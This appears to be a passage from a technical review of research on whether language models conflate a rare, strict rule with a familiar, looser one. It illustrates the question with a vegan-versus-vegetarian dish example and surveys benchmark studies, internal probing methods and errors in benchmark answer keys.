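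A model with zero sensitivity on dairy dishes may be conflating the vegan and vegetarian rules, or it may be unable to judge food at all. To find out which, the tester can measure sensitivity again on other vegan requests, with meat dishes as the cases to forbid and plant dishes as the cases to allow. If the model refuses 95 of 100 meat dishes and 1 of 100 plant dishes, its sensitivity is about 4.0. Combined with zero sensitivity on dairy, this is strong evidence that the model applies the vegetarian rule to vegans.

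The estimates are rough when one of the shares is close to 0 or 100%. If Model B wrongly refused two permitted dishes instead of one, its sensitivity would drop from 2.33 to 2.05.

### Three control conditions

Even a clear case of conflation does not show whether rarity, similarity or strictness caused it. The gluten-free diet can control for rarity if it is as rare in the training data as the vegan diet. If the model does equally badly on both, rarity may be enough to explain the failure. If it does well on gluten-free requests, as in the confusion table, the vegan rule's resemblance to a common rule is a more likely cause. The two diets should be about equally hard to apply, because otherwise the model might do better on gluten-free requests only because gluten is easier to recognise than dairy.

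The next control is a pair of rules in which the rarer one is looser. A developer can create this situation by training a model on more vegan than vegetarian requests, but someone testing a finished model has to find an existing pair. Pescatarians eat fish but no other meat, so their rule is looser than the vegetarian rule, and it is probably rarer in ordinary text. The tester can therefore ask whether a pescatarian can eat grilled salmon. If the model refuses salmon to pescatarians as often as it approves cheese for vegans, strictness is not needed to explain the error. If it rarely refuses the salmon, strictness may matter, but so may a general tendency to approve.

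The last control keeps the strict rule but gives it an invented name. Testers might tell the model that "velmic" people eat no animal products, then ask whether a velmic person can eat an omelette. The comparison prompt gives the same definition for "vegan". If the model makes the mistake only with the real name, its associations with that name are probably the cause. If it makes the mistake with both names, the cause is more likely the dish or the difficulty of applying the definition. Testers should try several invented names, because Weng and colleagues found that irrelevant additions to a policy, such as version numbers, changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts.

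Wu and Xiao made a similar comparison, but withheld the definitions. These are the error rates on their questions about made-up vocabularies:

| Type of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Invented words are the rarest of the three groups, but the models made more mistakes with familiar words that had a new meaning. So rarity alone can't explain the errors, and a word's familiar meaning seems to interfere with its new one. The evidence for conflation is indirect, because the words in each group had different meanings and the new meaning was not always stricter than the old one.

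### Stating a rule and applying it

A model that correctly says what vegans eat has not shown that it can use the rule. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define 32 concepts, such as a haiku or a slant rhyme, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to decide whether examples fitted the concepts they had defined correctly. They were wrong about just over a quarter of the examples, compared with the half they would have got wrong by guessing.

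The models in that study, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are now old, but newer research also finds a gap between having knowledge and using it. *KLEAR* (2026) tested eight models on Korean-language questions at levels that required increasing application of knowledge. Supplying the relevant knowledge raised accuracy at the middle level to between 83% and 100% for all but one model. With the same help, accuracy at the hardest level was only 63% to 94%. Adding statements about how to apply the knowledge raised every model's accuracy there by another 3 to 15 points. Models therefore still make some errors when they have the rule, and these errors need not involve confusing it with another rule.

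Unfamiliar procedures can be especially hard to follow. In *MalruleLib* (2026), models solved 65.7% of ordinary mathematics problems, but when the prompt described a mistaken method that a student might use, they correctly predicted the student's answer only 32.3% of the time. Training may have given the models a habit of producing correct answers, and a similar habit could lead them to apply a common rule in place of a rarer one. However, the two tasks differ in other ways, and the models may just have had trouble turning a description into exact steps.

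A model can also learn more than it can state. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tests for words that a model recognises and can produce after a small hint, but not from a definition alone. If the same can happen with rules, a model that fails to recite the vegan rule may still have learned it. Questions with fixed options can help, but a model may pick the right option because the question makes the answer obvious.

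The best evidence of conflation rather than ignorance is a model stating the vegan rule correctly, listing the omelette's ingredients correctly and still approving the dish for a vegan. The tester should ask these questions in separate conversations, so that the stated rule does not act as a reminder. Asking the model why it approved the dish is less useful, because Nunes and colleagues warn that models' explanations of their own abilities are misleading.

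### What internal probes can show

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for the rule there. They can train a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict something from the model's *activations*, the numbers its units produce while it processes a prompt. For a vegan's omelette, they might train one probe to detect that the diet is vegan and another to detect that the correct verdict is "refuse".

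Probes can find correct answers that a model does not give. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer on 74% of the trials that the model got wrong, 37 times the chance rate. A similar result for omelettes would be evidence that the model had taken in both the diet and the ingredients.

Recovering the correct verdict with a probe would not prove that the model had worked it out. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could recover correct sums more than 90% of the time, even when the model gave a wrong answer. But the probes could also recover the numbers in the question, so they might have learned to add them. Likewise, a probe that can detect "vegan" and "dairy" could combine them into "refuse" even if the model never did.

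Testing a probe under a different rule can show what it has learned to detect. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes such a test with two patterns, ABA and ABB. The researchers trained a probe on one pattern to predict whether a symbol was the right answer. When the same symbol is the right answer in the other pattern, it has a different role, so testing the probe there showed whether it followed the symbol's role or the right answer. It followed the role in early layers and the right answer in later ones. In the dish example, a probe trained on vegetarian requests to detect refusals might be detecting meat instead. Testing it on omelettes that the model correctly refuses for vegans would show which it detects.

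Information that is really present in a model's activations may still not influence its answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that the model never uses again. To test for influence, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses this method for a network trained on Othello moves, where probes could recover the position of the pieces from the activations. Researchers altered that internal record and checked whether the network's predicted moves were legal in the altered position. The paper concludes that the network does represent the board. Here, researchers could change the internal record of the diet from vegetarian to vegan. If that change affected the model's other answers about the customer but the model still approved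 the omelette, it would be ignoring the diet when it reaches a verdict.

A probe that finds nothing is also inconclusive. Many probes are linear, so they can only add up weighted activations, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that they may miss information stored in a more complicated form. The result also depends on the choice of labels. In the Othello network, linear probes worked well once researchers labeled the pieces "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

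### When the answer key is wrong

All the behavioural tests depend on knowing the correct verdicts. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, November 2026) audited nine public benchmarks that test whether AI systems can apply written rules. It found errors in answer keys, in the programs that produced them and in the software that scored responses.

The clearest measure of how often an answer key is wrong comes from the tax section of a benchmark called RuleArena. Taxpayers must enter zero on the form if a subtraction gives a negative number, but the program that computed the answer key left out that step. Correcting it changed 27 of the 300 answers, or 9%. In one case, the key listed a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owed $703. Rescoring the same responses with the corrected key gave each of three models 15 to 25 more correct answers.

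This 9% comes from a single mistake in one part of one benchmark. Xiao and Cai selected many of the other cases they examined, so they give no error rate for any benchmark as a whole. The faults they found vary greatly in size. In another tax test, the scoring software deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. Correcting the software raised the number of accepted answers from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91. In a benchmark of about 60,000 judgments on whether a system had broken a policy, 780 records belonged to groups with identical inputs but conflicting labels.

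One scoring error closely resembles conflation. A scheduling task in the WorkArena++ benchmark allowed a gap of at most one hour between requests, but its checker applied a 24-hour limit. Xiao and Cai submitted a schedule with a two-hour gap, and the checker accepted it. A model that confused the strict limit with the looser one would pass, and its developers would see no sign of the problem. An answer key that listed omelettes as vegan would hide conflation in the same way and also mark correct refusals as mistakes.

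Faulty items can also make a good model look as if it conflates the rules. If 9 of 100 supposedly diagnostic dishes were made with plant-based cheese and egg substitute, a perfect model would have a flip rate of 91%. Agreement between models does not show whether the models or the answer key is right. In Wu and Xiao's synthetic test, DeepSeek V4 Flash missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra missed, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were independent. Those questions may have been hard for both models, but a wrong key would also make both models appear to be wrong on the same questions. When two other models checked 20 questions from each of the study's four sets, both agreed with the key on 18 of the synthetic questions but only 3 of those about Reddit communities.

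Some questions have no single correct answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the example of "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. If the answer key uses one legitimate reading and the model uses another, their disagreement is not evidence that the model conflated two rules. A tester should leave such cases out or specify the intended reading.

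For the remaining cases, someone who knows the rule can work out the answers without seeing the key. *FactoryBench* (2026) tests models on sensor readings from industrial robots, and it had an expert answer 60 of its questions. The expert scored at least 96% on each of the two easier levels, where the best model scored about 68%, so faulty questions were not the main cause of the models' low scores there. On the next level, which covers what would have happened under different conditions, the expert scored only 62.5% and one model did better.

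## Language models on rare variants of familiar tasks

Since 2023, researchers have tested language models on unusual versions of tasks that the models handle better in their familiar form. When a model fails the unusual version, these tests can help show whether it gave the answer to the familiar one, as it would if it conflated the two, or made some other error. But none of the tests set a strict rule against a similar, looser one, and none had all the controls needed to separate the effects of rarity, similarity and strictness.

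### Acronyms, Pig Latin and ciphers

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) therefore predicted that models would do better on a task that such text often illustrates than on a rarer task of equal difficulty. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on seven pairs of tasks. GPT-4, the stronger of the two, did better on the common task in every pair.

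In one pair of tasks, the model had to spell a word by joining either the first or the second letters of seven other words. GPT-4 was right 76% of the time with first letters and 3% with second letters. The answers were the same in both tasks and the seven words came from the same vocabulary, so neither can explain the gap.

Another pair used Pig Latin, a children's code that moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "ay", so that "should" becomes "ouldshay". McCoy and colleagues invented a version, Boar Etruscan, that adds "uv" instead. GPT-4 correctly converted 39% of sentences into Pig Latin and 13% into Boar Etruscan. Pig Latin also has several real variants, which differ only in what they add to words beginning with a vowel. Across four of these, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 42% to 23% as the variants became rarer in a sample of internet text.

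The results were most uneven for shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, the shift Julius Caesar used. It decoded only 2% with a shift of 2, which should be no harder to work out than a shift of 3.

Only some of the wrong answers that McCoy and colleagues print seem to come from confusing a rare variant of a task with a more common one. In the Pig Latin variants that turn "in" into "inyay", "inhay" or "insay", GPT-4 wrote "inay", the form from a more common variant. In the "insay" variant, it still correctly wrote "ofsay" and "artsay" for "of" and "art", so it had not ignored the instruction completely.

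In the other examples, GPT-4's answer is wrong but doesn't match what the more common rule would give. When asked for the second letters of "aplenty, maestro, precept, strayed, figment, megaton, ascetic", which spell "PARTIES", it wrote "PLEEGET". The first letters would have given "AMPSFMA". When it had to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6. The correct answer is 490.2, and the similar but more familiar formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit gives 622.4. With a cipher shift of 8, it turned a sentence about there being another reason into one about thinking and being silent. Using a more common shift by mistake would have produced gibberish.

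Rarity can therefore lower a model's accuracy without making it do the common task instead. A developer who saw only the scores of 76% and 3% might wrongly conclude that GPT-4 kept using the first letters.

### When a model reasons first

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated five of the comparisons with OpenAI's o1, an early *reasoning model* trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. The gaps in accuracy almost disappeared. o1 was right 100% of the time on acronyms made from first letters and 99.9% of the time on those made from second letters.

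Scores close to 100% can hide a difference in difficulty, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. On ciphers, it did equally well with a common and a rare shift when the hidden message was an ordinary sentence, but better with the common shift when the message was an unlikely string of words.

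They also counted the tokens (short pieces of text) in o1's reasoning. It used far more for the rare cipher and the rare acronym task than for the common versions, although its accuracy was nearly the same. In the other three pairs, the rare and common versions took about the same number. On at least some rare tasks, o1 seems to have reached similar accuracy by reasoning at greater length. The results show how often o1 was wrong but not what its wrong answers were, so they don't establish whether its remaining errors came from doing the familiar task instead.

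### Altered versions of well-known problems

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) changes a detail in well-known problems. Each altered problem still closely resembles one with a familiar answer, whereas text coded with a rare cipher shift of 8 does not. In Fibonacci's puzzle about rabbits that multiply every month, for example, the rabbits become permanently infertile, so their number never changes. Another puzzle states that it is not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic problem about moving discs between pegs.

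The set has 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles. Jang and colleagues gave them to seven pairs of models, each consisting of an ordinary model and a reasoning model, or of one model with its reasoning mode off and on. An AI judge read the start of each response to check whether the model had taken in the altered condition. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

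| | Reasoning mode off | Reasoning mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: took in the condition | 84% | 96% |
| Puzzles: correct answer | 68% | 37% |
| Competition mathematics: took in the condition | 91% | 77% |
| Competition mathematics: correct answer | 43% | 30% |

With its reasoning mode on, the model solved 73% of the original competition problems but fewer than half as many of the altered ones. On the puzzles, reasoning made the model more likely to notice the altered condition but much less likely to answer correctly. When it did notice the condition, it answered correctly 38% of the time with reasoning on and 74% with reasoning off. Overlooking the change therefore cannot explain most of these errors.

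In some of these errors, the model's written reasoning shows it replacing an unusual condition with a familiar one. One model reinterpreted "permanently infertile" as temporarily infertile and then solved the original rabbit puzzle. Another treated the statement that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi as a typo.

To measure this more widely, Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of a model's reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems, then calculated the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution. Accuracy hardly changed until that share reached about 40%, then dropped sharply. When reasoning models answered incorrectly, the share tended to rise as they reasoned. Because the measure describes the reasoning and not the final answer, it doesn't show how many wrong answers would have been right for the original problem.

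Reasoning did not always lower accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, solved about 66% of the puzzles with or without reasoning, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B solved more than its non-reasoning counterpart (38% against 30%).

Simple remedies helped Qwen3-32B only partly. Jang and colleagues tried three hints, including a statement that the problem had no typing errors. The best hint raised the model's score on the altered competition problems from 30% to 43%. Cutting its reasoning short raised that score to 51% but lowered its score on the original problems from 73% to 29%.

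Some of the alterations resemble a stricter rule. One mathematics problem, for example, requires a positive real number where the original allowed complex numbers. But many of the puzzles drop a constraint instead of adding one, and the results do not separate the two kinds of alteration.

### Redefined symbols and misleading resemblance

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. One task they tried requires the model to answer a question using a redefined symbol, for instance with π set to 462. A model that confused the old and new meanings would answer as if π were still about 3.14.

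Longer reasoning did not cause that problem here. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were about equally accurate however long they reasoned, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 became more accurate as it reasoned longer. The comparison measured only accuracy, so it does not show whether the remaining errors came from the symbols' usual meanings. The models Wu and Xiao tested had much more trouble with familiar words in a new sense, but in that test they had to answer without seeing the definition.

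The results were different when a trivial question only looked like a famous problem. Gema and colleagues wrote 812 such questions. In one, there is a 50.7% chance that two people in a room share a birthday, and the task is to say how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but the wording resembles the birthday paradox, in which a group needs only 23 people for a shared birthday to be more likely than not.

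Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate on these questions as they reasoned for longer. They typically began by naming the familiar paradox and then tried to apply its solution, which led to the wrong answers.

The evidence for o3 is less direct because outside researchers cannot read its reasoning. Its accuracy rose when Gema and colleagues added irrelevant mathematical sentences to the question, although extra material would normally make a question harder. The added sentences made the paradox less recognisable, and Gema and colleagues infer that o3 had been responding to the question's resemblance to the paradox.

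The models may have done better with redefined symbols than with the birthday question because a redefinition such as π = 462 makes the change explicit. In the birthday question, a model has to notice that it is being asked something different. This would not explain the results on the infertile rabbits puzzle, which also states its change plainly.

### Everyday defaults

Some familiar rules are habits of judgment, such as walking when the destination is close. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested whether models can set such habits aside. In one of its 100 questions, someone returning a rental car to an agency across the street asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to get there too.

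Tang tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, was right 80.3% of the time and answered 74.0% of the questions correctly on every attempt. GPT-4o was right only 39.7% of the time. Tang reports ten attempts per question but also 300 responses per model, which would mean only three attempts per question. In each of the two models tested with and without extended reasoning, it raised overall accuracy by about three percentage points but lowered accuracy on some kinds of question.

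Tang attributes the errors to defaults that are right in most similar situations. The scoring recorded only whether answers were right or wrong, but when a question offers just two options, such as walking and driving, the wrong one must be the default. A model that guessed would also choose the default half the time. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini got every two-option question wrong, which is very unlikely to happen by guessing. The average over all eight models was 40%, which is close enough to half that it could come from a mixture of models that follow the default, models that guess and models that recognize that the default is wrong.

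Tang did not pair each question with one in which walking was the right answer, so even a score of zero could come from a model that always recommends walking. Tang also did not formally measure how well people do on the questions.

### Changing the rules of a game

Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026), in *Absurd World*, kept the task fixed and changed only the rules. Two teams take five penalty shots each, and the model reads a commentary and names the winner or declares a tie. Under the ordinary rules a hit scores a point and the higher score wins. In one altered version a miss scores the point, and in another the lower score wins. Albright and colleagues tested 14 models on 100 matches under each set of rules:

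| Models | Ordinary rules | Lower score wins | Misses score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 reasoning models | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 cheaper models without reasoning | 98.8% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| 7 more expensive models without reasoning | 93.7% | 91.0% | 84.6% |

Both teams take five shots, so the team with more misses always has fewer hits. A model that always counted hits when misses score would therefore name the loser as the winner, and would be right only when the match was a tie. If every shot is equally likely to hit or miss, ties occur in 252 of 1,024 cases, or about 25%.

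No model did that badly. Google's Gemma 2 27B scored lowest when misses counted, at 48%, compared with 81% under the ordinary rules. So it did not apply the ordinary rules in every match, though it may have in some.

The two altered versions also have the same winner in every match, because the team with fewer hits wins in both. Yet Gemma 2 27B scored 78% when the lower score won and 48% when misses earned points, while GPT-4.1 mini scored 78% when the lower score won and 100% when misses earned points. The difficulty therefore depended on which rule changed, not only on having to reverse the usual result, and a different version was harder for each model.

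Albright and colleagues do not claim that their models fell back on the ordinary rules. In a separate analysis, models tended to be less certain when they were wrong, and the researchers point out that such errors could be due to chance. Some of the models also made mistakes under the ordinary rules, where there was nothing to conflate. Counting how many wrong answers named the team that would have won an ordinary match would help settle whether the models were applying the ordinary rules.

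When the prompt included three solved examples, average accuracy over all the rule sets fell from 94.6% to 81.8%. Accuracy fell by about as much under the ordinary rules, so the drop does not show that examples make unusual rules in particular harder to follow.

### Close variants of easy questions

Newer models have surpassed most of those in the tests described so far. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently 18 models, including some of the strongest available in November 2026, answer questions that people find easy. They wrote 136 questions and added three close variants of each that require the same skill. A variant might rename things, reorder clauses or change a picture. Each model answered all 544 versions six times.

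The five best models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers in a row. On this measure the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

Some drop is unavoidable when one mistake makes the whole set count as wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of individual answers right. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have given 16 right answers in a row only about 70% of the time (0.978 to the power of 16). It did much better because it failed repeatedly on a few versions and almost never on the rest. Both conflation and misreading would produce repeated errors like these.

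Kelly and colleagues had another AI model sort the wrong answers by cause. It classed 73% as errors in reading an image, such as miscounting objects, and 8% as cases where the tested model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of attending to the changed detail. The cases in the 8% group made up less than 1% of all responses. The 8% figure combines two kinds of error, and it is approximate because the sorting model read only one failed response for each model and question.

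Recent models still sometimes answer the familiar question instead of the one they were asked, but this was a minor source of error on this test. The test does not show how often it happens in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only versions that at least one earlier model had failed, which should make errors more common than usual. They also did not compare common tasks with rare ones. The variants were not designed to be rarer than the original questions, and the 12 best models' scores on the variants and the originals differed by no more than 4.5 percentage points.

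One group of questions is closer to strict rules because it tests bans and formatting instructions that require a model to suppress its natural response. On these, the share of question sets that models got entirely right was, on average, 28.5 percentage points higher at their highest reasoning setting than at their lowest. But in Jang and colleagues' tests, reasoning often lowered accuracy. Newer models may be better at using reasoning to keep to an unusual condition, but the questions also differ, so the comparison does not establish how much the models have improved.

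### When the prompt names no rule

In all of these tests, the prompt contained the information needed to reach the right answer, but people often leave such information out. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) examined what models do when the answer to a legal or administrative question depends on the country but the question doesn't name one. They wrote 60 short prompts, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", and gave them in English and Chinese to seven models, four from US developers and three from Chinese developers.

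Each prompt came with no general instruction, a request for a helpful and concise answer, or a request for a single best answer, for a total of 2,520 responses. A bilingual annotator read them all and recorded which country's rules each one used. A second annotator independently labelled 150 of them and agreed with the first on 83% of those.

When the instruction asked for a single answer, the models used US rules in 74.5% of replies to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3% of replies to Chinese prompts. The prompt language shifted the answers in the same direction in all seven models, wherever their developers were based.

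Without an instruction to give one answer, the models applied a single country's rules less often, especially in English. The US-developed models used US rules in 29% of their English replies and Chinese rules in 43% of their Chinese replies. For the Chinese-developed models, the figures were 16% and 62%. Most of the other replies compared several countries or gave only general principles. Asking for one answer made the models' assumptions more visible, but it also removed the comparisons that might have warned a user that the rules vary.

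These replies apply a default rather than override a stated rule, because a prompt that names no country has no single correct set of rules. The equivalent in the dish example is a customer who asks about an omelette without naming a diet. An assistant that assumes the customer is vegetarian may be making the best available guess, though it could also ask.

The guess is riskier when it is based on language, because many people ask in a language other than the one associated with the country they live in. An English prompt might come from someone in Germany who needs to know about German unemployment insurance. Wang and Suresh did not study what users do with the answers and could not rule out hidden instructions from the companies that run some of the models.

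To test for conflation, a researcher would have to name a country whose rule is stricter than the American one and ask about a case where the two rules give different answers. Wang and Suresh cite a report in the Canadian business press about accountants who had to correct AI advice that applied US tax rules to Canadian taxpayers. This was conflation only if the taxpayers had told the model where they lived.

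## Giving the model the written rule in its prompt

A developer whose assistant applies American tax rules to Canadians can paste the Canadian rules into the prompt. This is the simplest way to give the model the rules, because it needs no further training. If the assistant still makes mistakes, the cause cannot be that it lacked the rule.

Researchers have tested many models with real and invented rulebooks in their prompts. The main tests did not vary how common each rule was, so they can show whether models confuse similar rules in the prompt, but not whether a rule's rarity makes the confusion worse.

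### Choosing between similar rules

*RULEARENA* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on 816 problems based on 95 real rules about airline baggage fees, US income tax and transactions involving NBA basketball players. Each prompt included the rules for its subject, which could be up to 20,000 tokens long. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, but their errors are still instructive.

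Zhou and colleagues calculated each rule's precision, meaning the share of problems that called for the rule among those where a model applied it. Average precision was 100% for airline fees and tax but 50% for basketball, where many rules have close substitutes. Four of the five basketball rules with the lowest precision had an alternative that covers the same situation under different conditions.

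The method may exaggerate this contrast. GPT-4o read each answer and recorded which rules the model had used. For airline and tax problems, it filled in a form based on the correct calculation, which left little room to record an irrelevant rule. For basketball, it judged whether the model had applied each of the 54 rules.

One of the basketball errors looks very much like conflation. The NBA caps what a team may spend on salaries, but exceptions let teams exceed the cap to sign some players. A team above the cap could use an exception for a first-year salary of up to about $12.8 million, while the exception for a team below the cap was limited to about $8.0 million. The model correctly classified the team in the problem, with $140 million in salaries, as below the cap, but then gave it the larger exception.

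A salary of $10 million would show which exception the model was applying, because only the larger one allows it. Both exceptions allow a salary of $5 million, and neither allows $15 million. The smaller exception is stricter because it has a lower salary limit and allows only shorter contracts. The model had both rules in its prompt and had read the team's position correctly, so neither a missing rule nor a misread salary explains the mistake.

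But the smaller exception may not be the rarer one. Zhou and colleagues measured how well models used each rule, not how often it appears in the models' training text. A single example also can't show whether models make the reverse mistake just as often. In this case a looser rule replaced a stricter one, but that isn't evidence that a common rule replaced a rare one.

Models also left out relevant rules. The rules they omitted most often were mainly ones that apply only under certain conditions, such as the fee for an oversized bag. The vegan rule is also conditional, since it applies only when a customer is vegan. But omitting a condition does not always make the result more lenient. In one problem, a bag was both too large and too heavy, and the airline charges only the higher of the two fees. The model left out that condition and charged $230 instead of $200.

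### Exceptions, conditions and invented frameworks

Newer models still make many mistakes of this kind. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, gave models 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot and asked which rules of a written policy the chatbot had broken. They wrote three policies for each conversation. The first has independent rules. The second adds exceptions, which can excuse a breach, and conditional rules, which can make a rule stricter. The third also has exceptions and conditions, but it is written in terms of an invented framework whose concepts the prompt defines.

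The conditional rules are the closest match to the vegan rule, under which an omelette is acceptable until the customer mentions being vegan. In one conversation, a user wants to include location data and describes the project as research only. This triggers a requirement for written consent, so advice that would otherwise be acceptable breaks the policy.

The table shows how often GPT-5.5, the best model on the main measure, listed exactly the right set of broken rules. The last row is a rough estimate of how often it would do so if only the number of rules changed.

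| | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of rules | 16.1 | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| Exactly right | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Expected from the number of rules | 54% | 33% | 28% |

A list counts as exactly right only if the model judges every rule correctly, so longer policies are harder even when each rule is equally easy. A model that judged each rule correctly 96.2% of the time would get all 16 rules right 54% of the time and all 29 rules right 33% of the time. The drop from 54% to 35% therefore does not prove that exceptions and conditions are harder to apply. The calculation assumes that rules are equally difficult and errors are independent, but neither is quite true. For most models, exceptions caused more of the errors at this level than any other kind of rule.

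Zhang and colleagues examined individual errors and found that models often applied an exception too readily. A model would react to one phrase that resembled the exception's condition and miss other details that ruled it out. This is nearly the reverse of conflation, because the model applies a special rule where the general one holds. Similarly, it would be a mistake to refuse to serve a vegetarian an omelette because they mentioned a vegan friend.

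The number of rules does not explain the fall to 12.9% under invented frameworks. Unfamiliar concepts may be responsible, but these policies also differed in other ways. The average input grew from about 2,800 to 4,300 tokens, and the average number of conditional rules rose from seven to ten. The model also had to learn a set of definitions before judging anything, and a different AI system wrote the policies. Measuring the effect of unfamiliarity alone would require changing only the names, for example by replacing "vegan" with "velmic".

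An invented framework has no well-known rule of the same name for a model to apply instead. If familiar rules were the main source of error, the invented versions might have been easier. They were much harder, which suggests that many errors come from the difficulty of applying a complicated policy. But the invented versions were also longer and more complex, which could have hidden some benefit of having no familiar rule.

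### Finding the rule and applying it

A model can fail by overlooking a rule or by misusing one it has found. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both in *RuleWeaver*. They gave 11 models 96 scenarios, each with a question and a pool of 200 rules, five of which were relevant. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 100. The highest score was 53.8, which GPT-5.5 got on questions whose five rules all came from the same collection of documents.

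The models missed at least one relevant rule in 72% of their answers. About 290 answers cited all five relevant rules, but 66% of those still misapplied at least one. Rules with exceptions were the hardest type, and models applied them correctly 34.6% of the time, compared with 42.7% for rules that conflicted with others.

Performance was worse with a larger pool of rules. MiniMax-M2.7 scored 40.5 when the prompt contained only the relevant rules and 25.4 when it contained 200. Even with only the relevant rules, the model lost more than half of the points. Yu and colleagues switched off reasoning modes where they could, so the models might have done better at their normal settings.

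They built the rules by adding complications to simple ones, producing groups of variants of the same rule. The five relevant rules in each question came from different groups, so the questions were not designed to test whether models can tell variants apart. A direct test of conflation would place a simple rule beside its stricter variant in a question where only the stricter one applies.

Legal rules are difficult for models to apply even when the prompt contains little else. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks on US taxes, airline baggage, immigration appeals and state housing law, each supplied with the relevant rules. OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the hardest tax calculations, at 44.4%. That set has only 35 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 29% to 60%.

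The hard housing questions are more revealing because they need only a yes or no and their statutes average 588 tokens. When models answered directly, they scored between 17 and 32 out of 100 on a measure that averages performance on the two answers. Flipping a coin would score about 50, so the models were consistently choosing the wrong answer rather than guessing.

Models could produce such a pattern by conflating states' laws and applying the law of a more familiar state. Misleading wording or wrong labels could also produce it, and any set of unusually hard questions will contain many that models tend to get wrong. Comparing the wrong answers with other states' laws would help separate these explanations.

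### When the prompt contradicts what the model remembers

Other research seems to point the other way, finding that models' answers readily follow what is in their prompts. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, and put a false answer in the prompt, such as the wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the false answer about 98% of the time.

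In another condition, the models answered from memory before seeing the false sentence, and they adopted its answer less often. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer on 95% of the most obscure questions and 71% of the best-known ones. The difference was almost the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Gemini nearly always switched.

Instructions about which source to trust had the largest effect. When the prompt told models to use only the document, all five did so essentially every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 gave the document's answer 6% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%.

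These figures overstate how easily a prompt displaces knowledge. Without any document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct answer for the prompt to displace. The experiment also tested facts, not rules. If the results carry over to rules, a very common rule should be harder to displace, as a well-known fact is. A developer would then do best to supply the strict rule before the model gives its first verdict and tell the model to rely on that rule alone.

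A stated definition can also have less effect as the prompt goes on. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B, an older and fairly small model, to interpret one word as if it were another. In one example, the model was told to read "letter" as "mouse" and then had to complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the redefined word from 0% to 59%.

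Goworek and Dubossarsky then added an ordinary sentence about a mouse eating crumbs between the instruction and the test. That was enough to make "mouse" the likelier completion again, although the same sentence had little effect without the instruction. The experiment measured which word the model produced, which is not quite the same as how it understood the word.

A similar reversal could happen by accident. Suppose a caterer's prompt defines "vegetarian" to exclude dairy, and a customer then writes that the vegetarian guests loved last year's cheese tart. The customer is only using the word in its ordinary sense, but the remark might make the model less likely to apply the caterer's definition.

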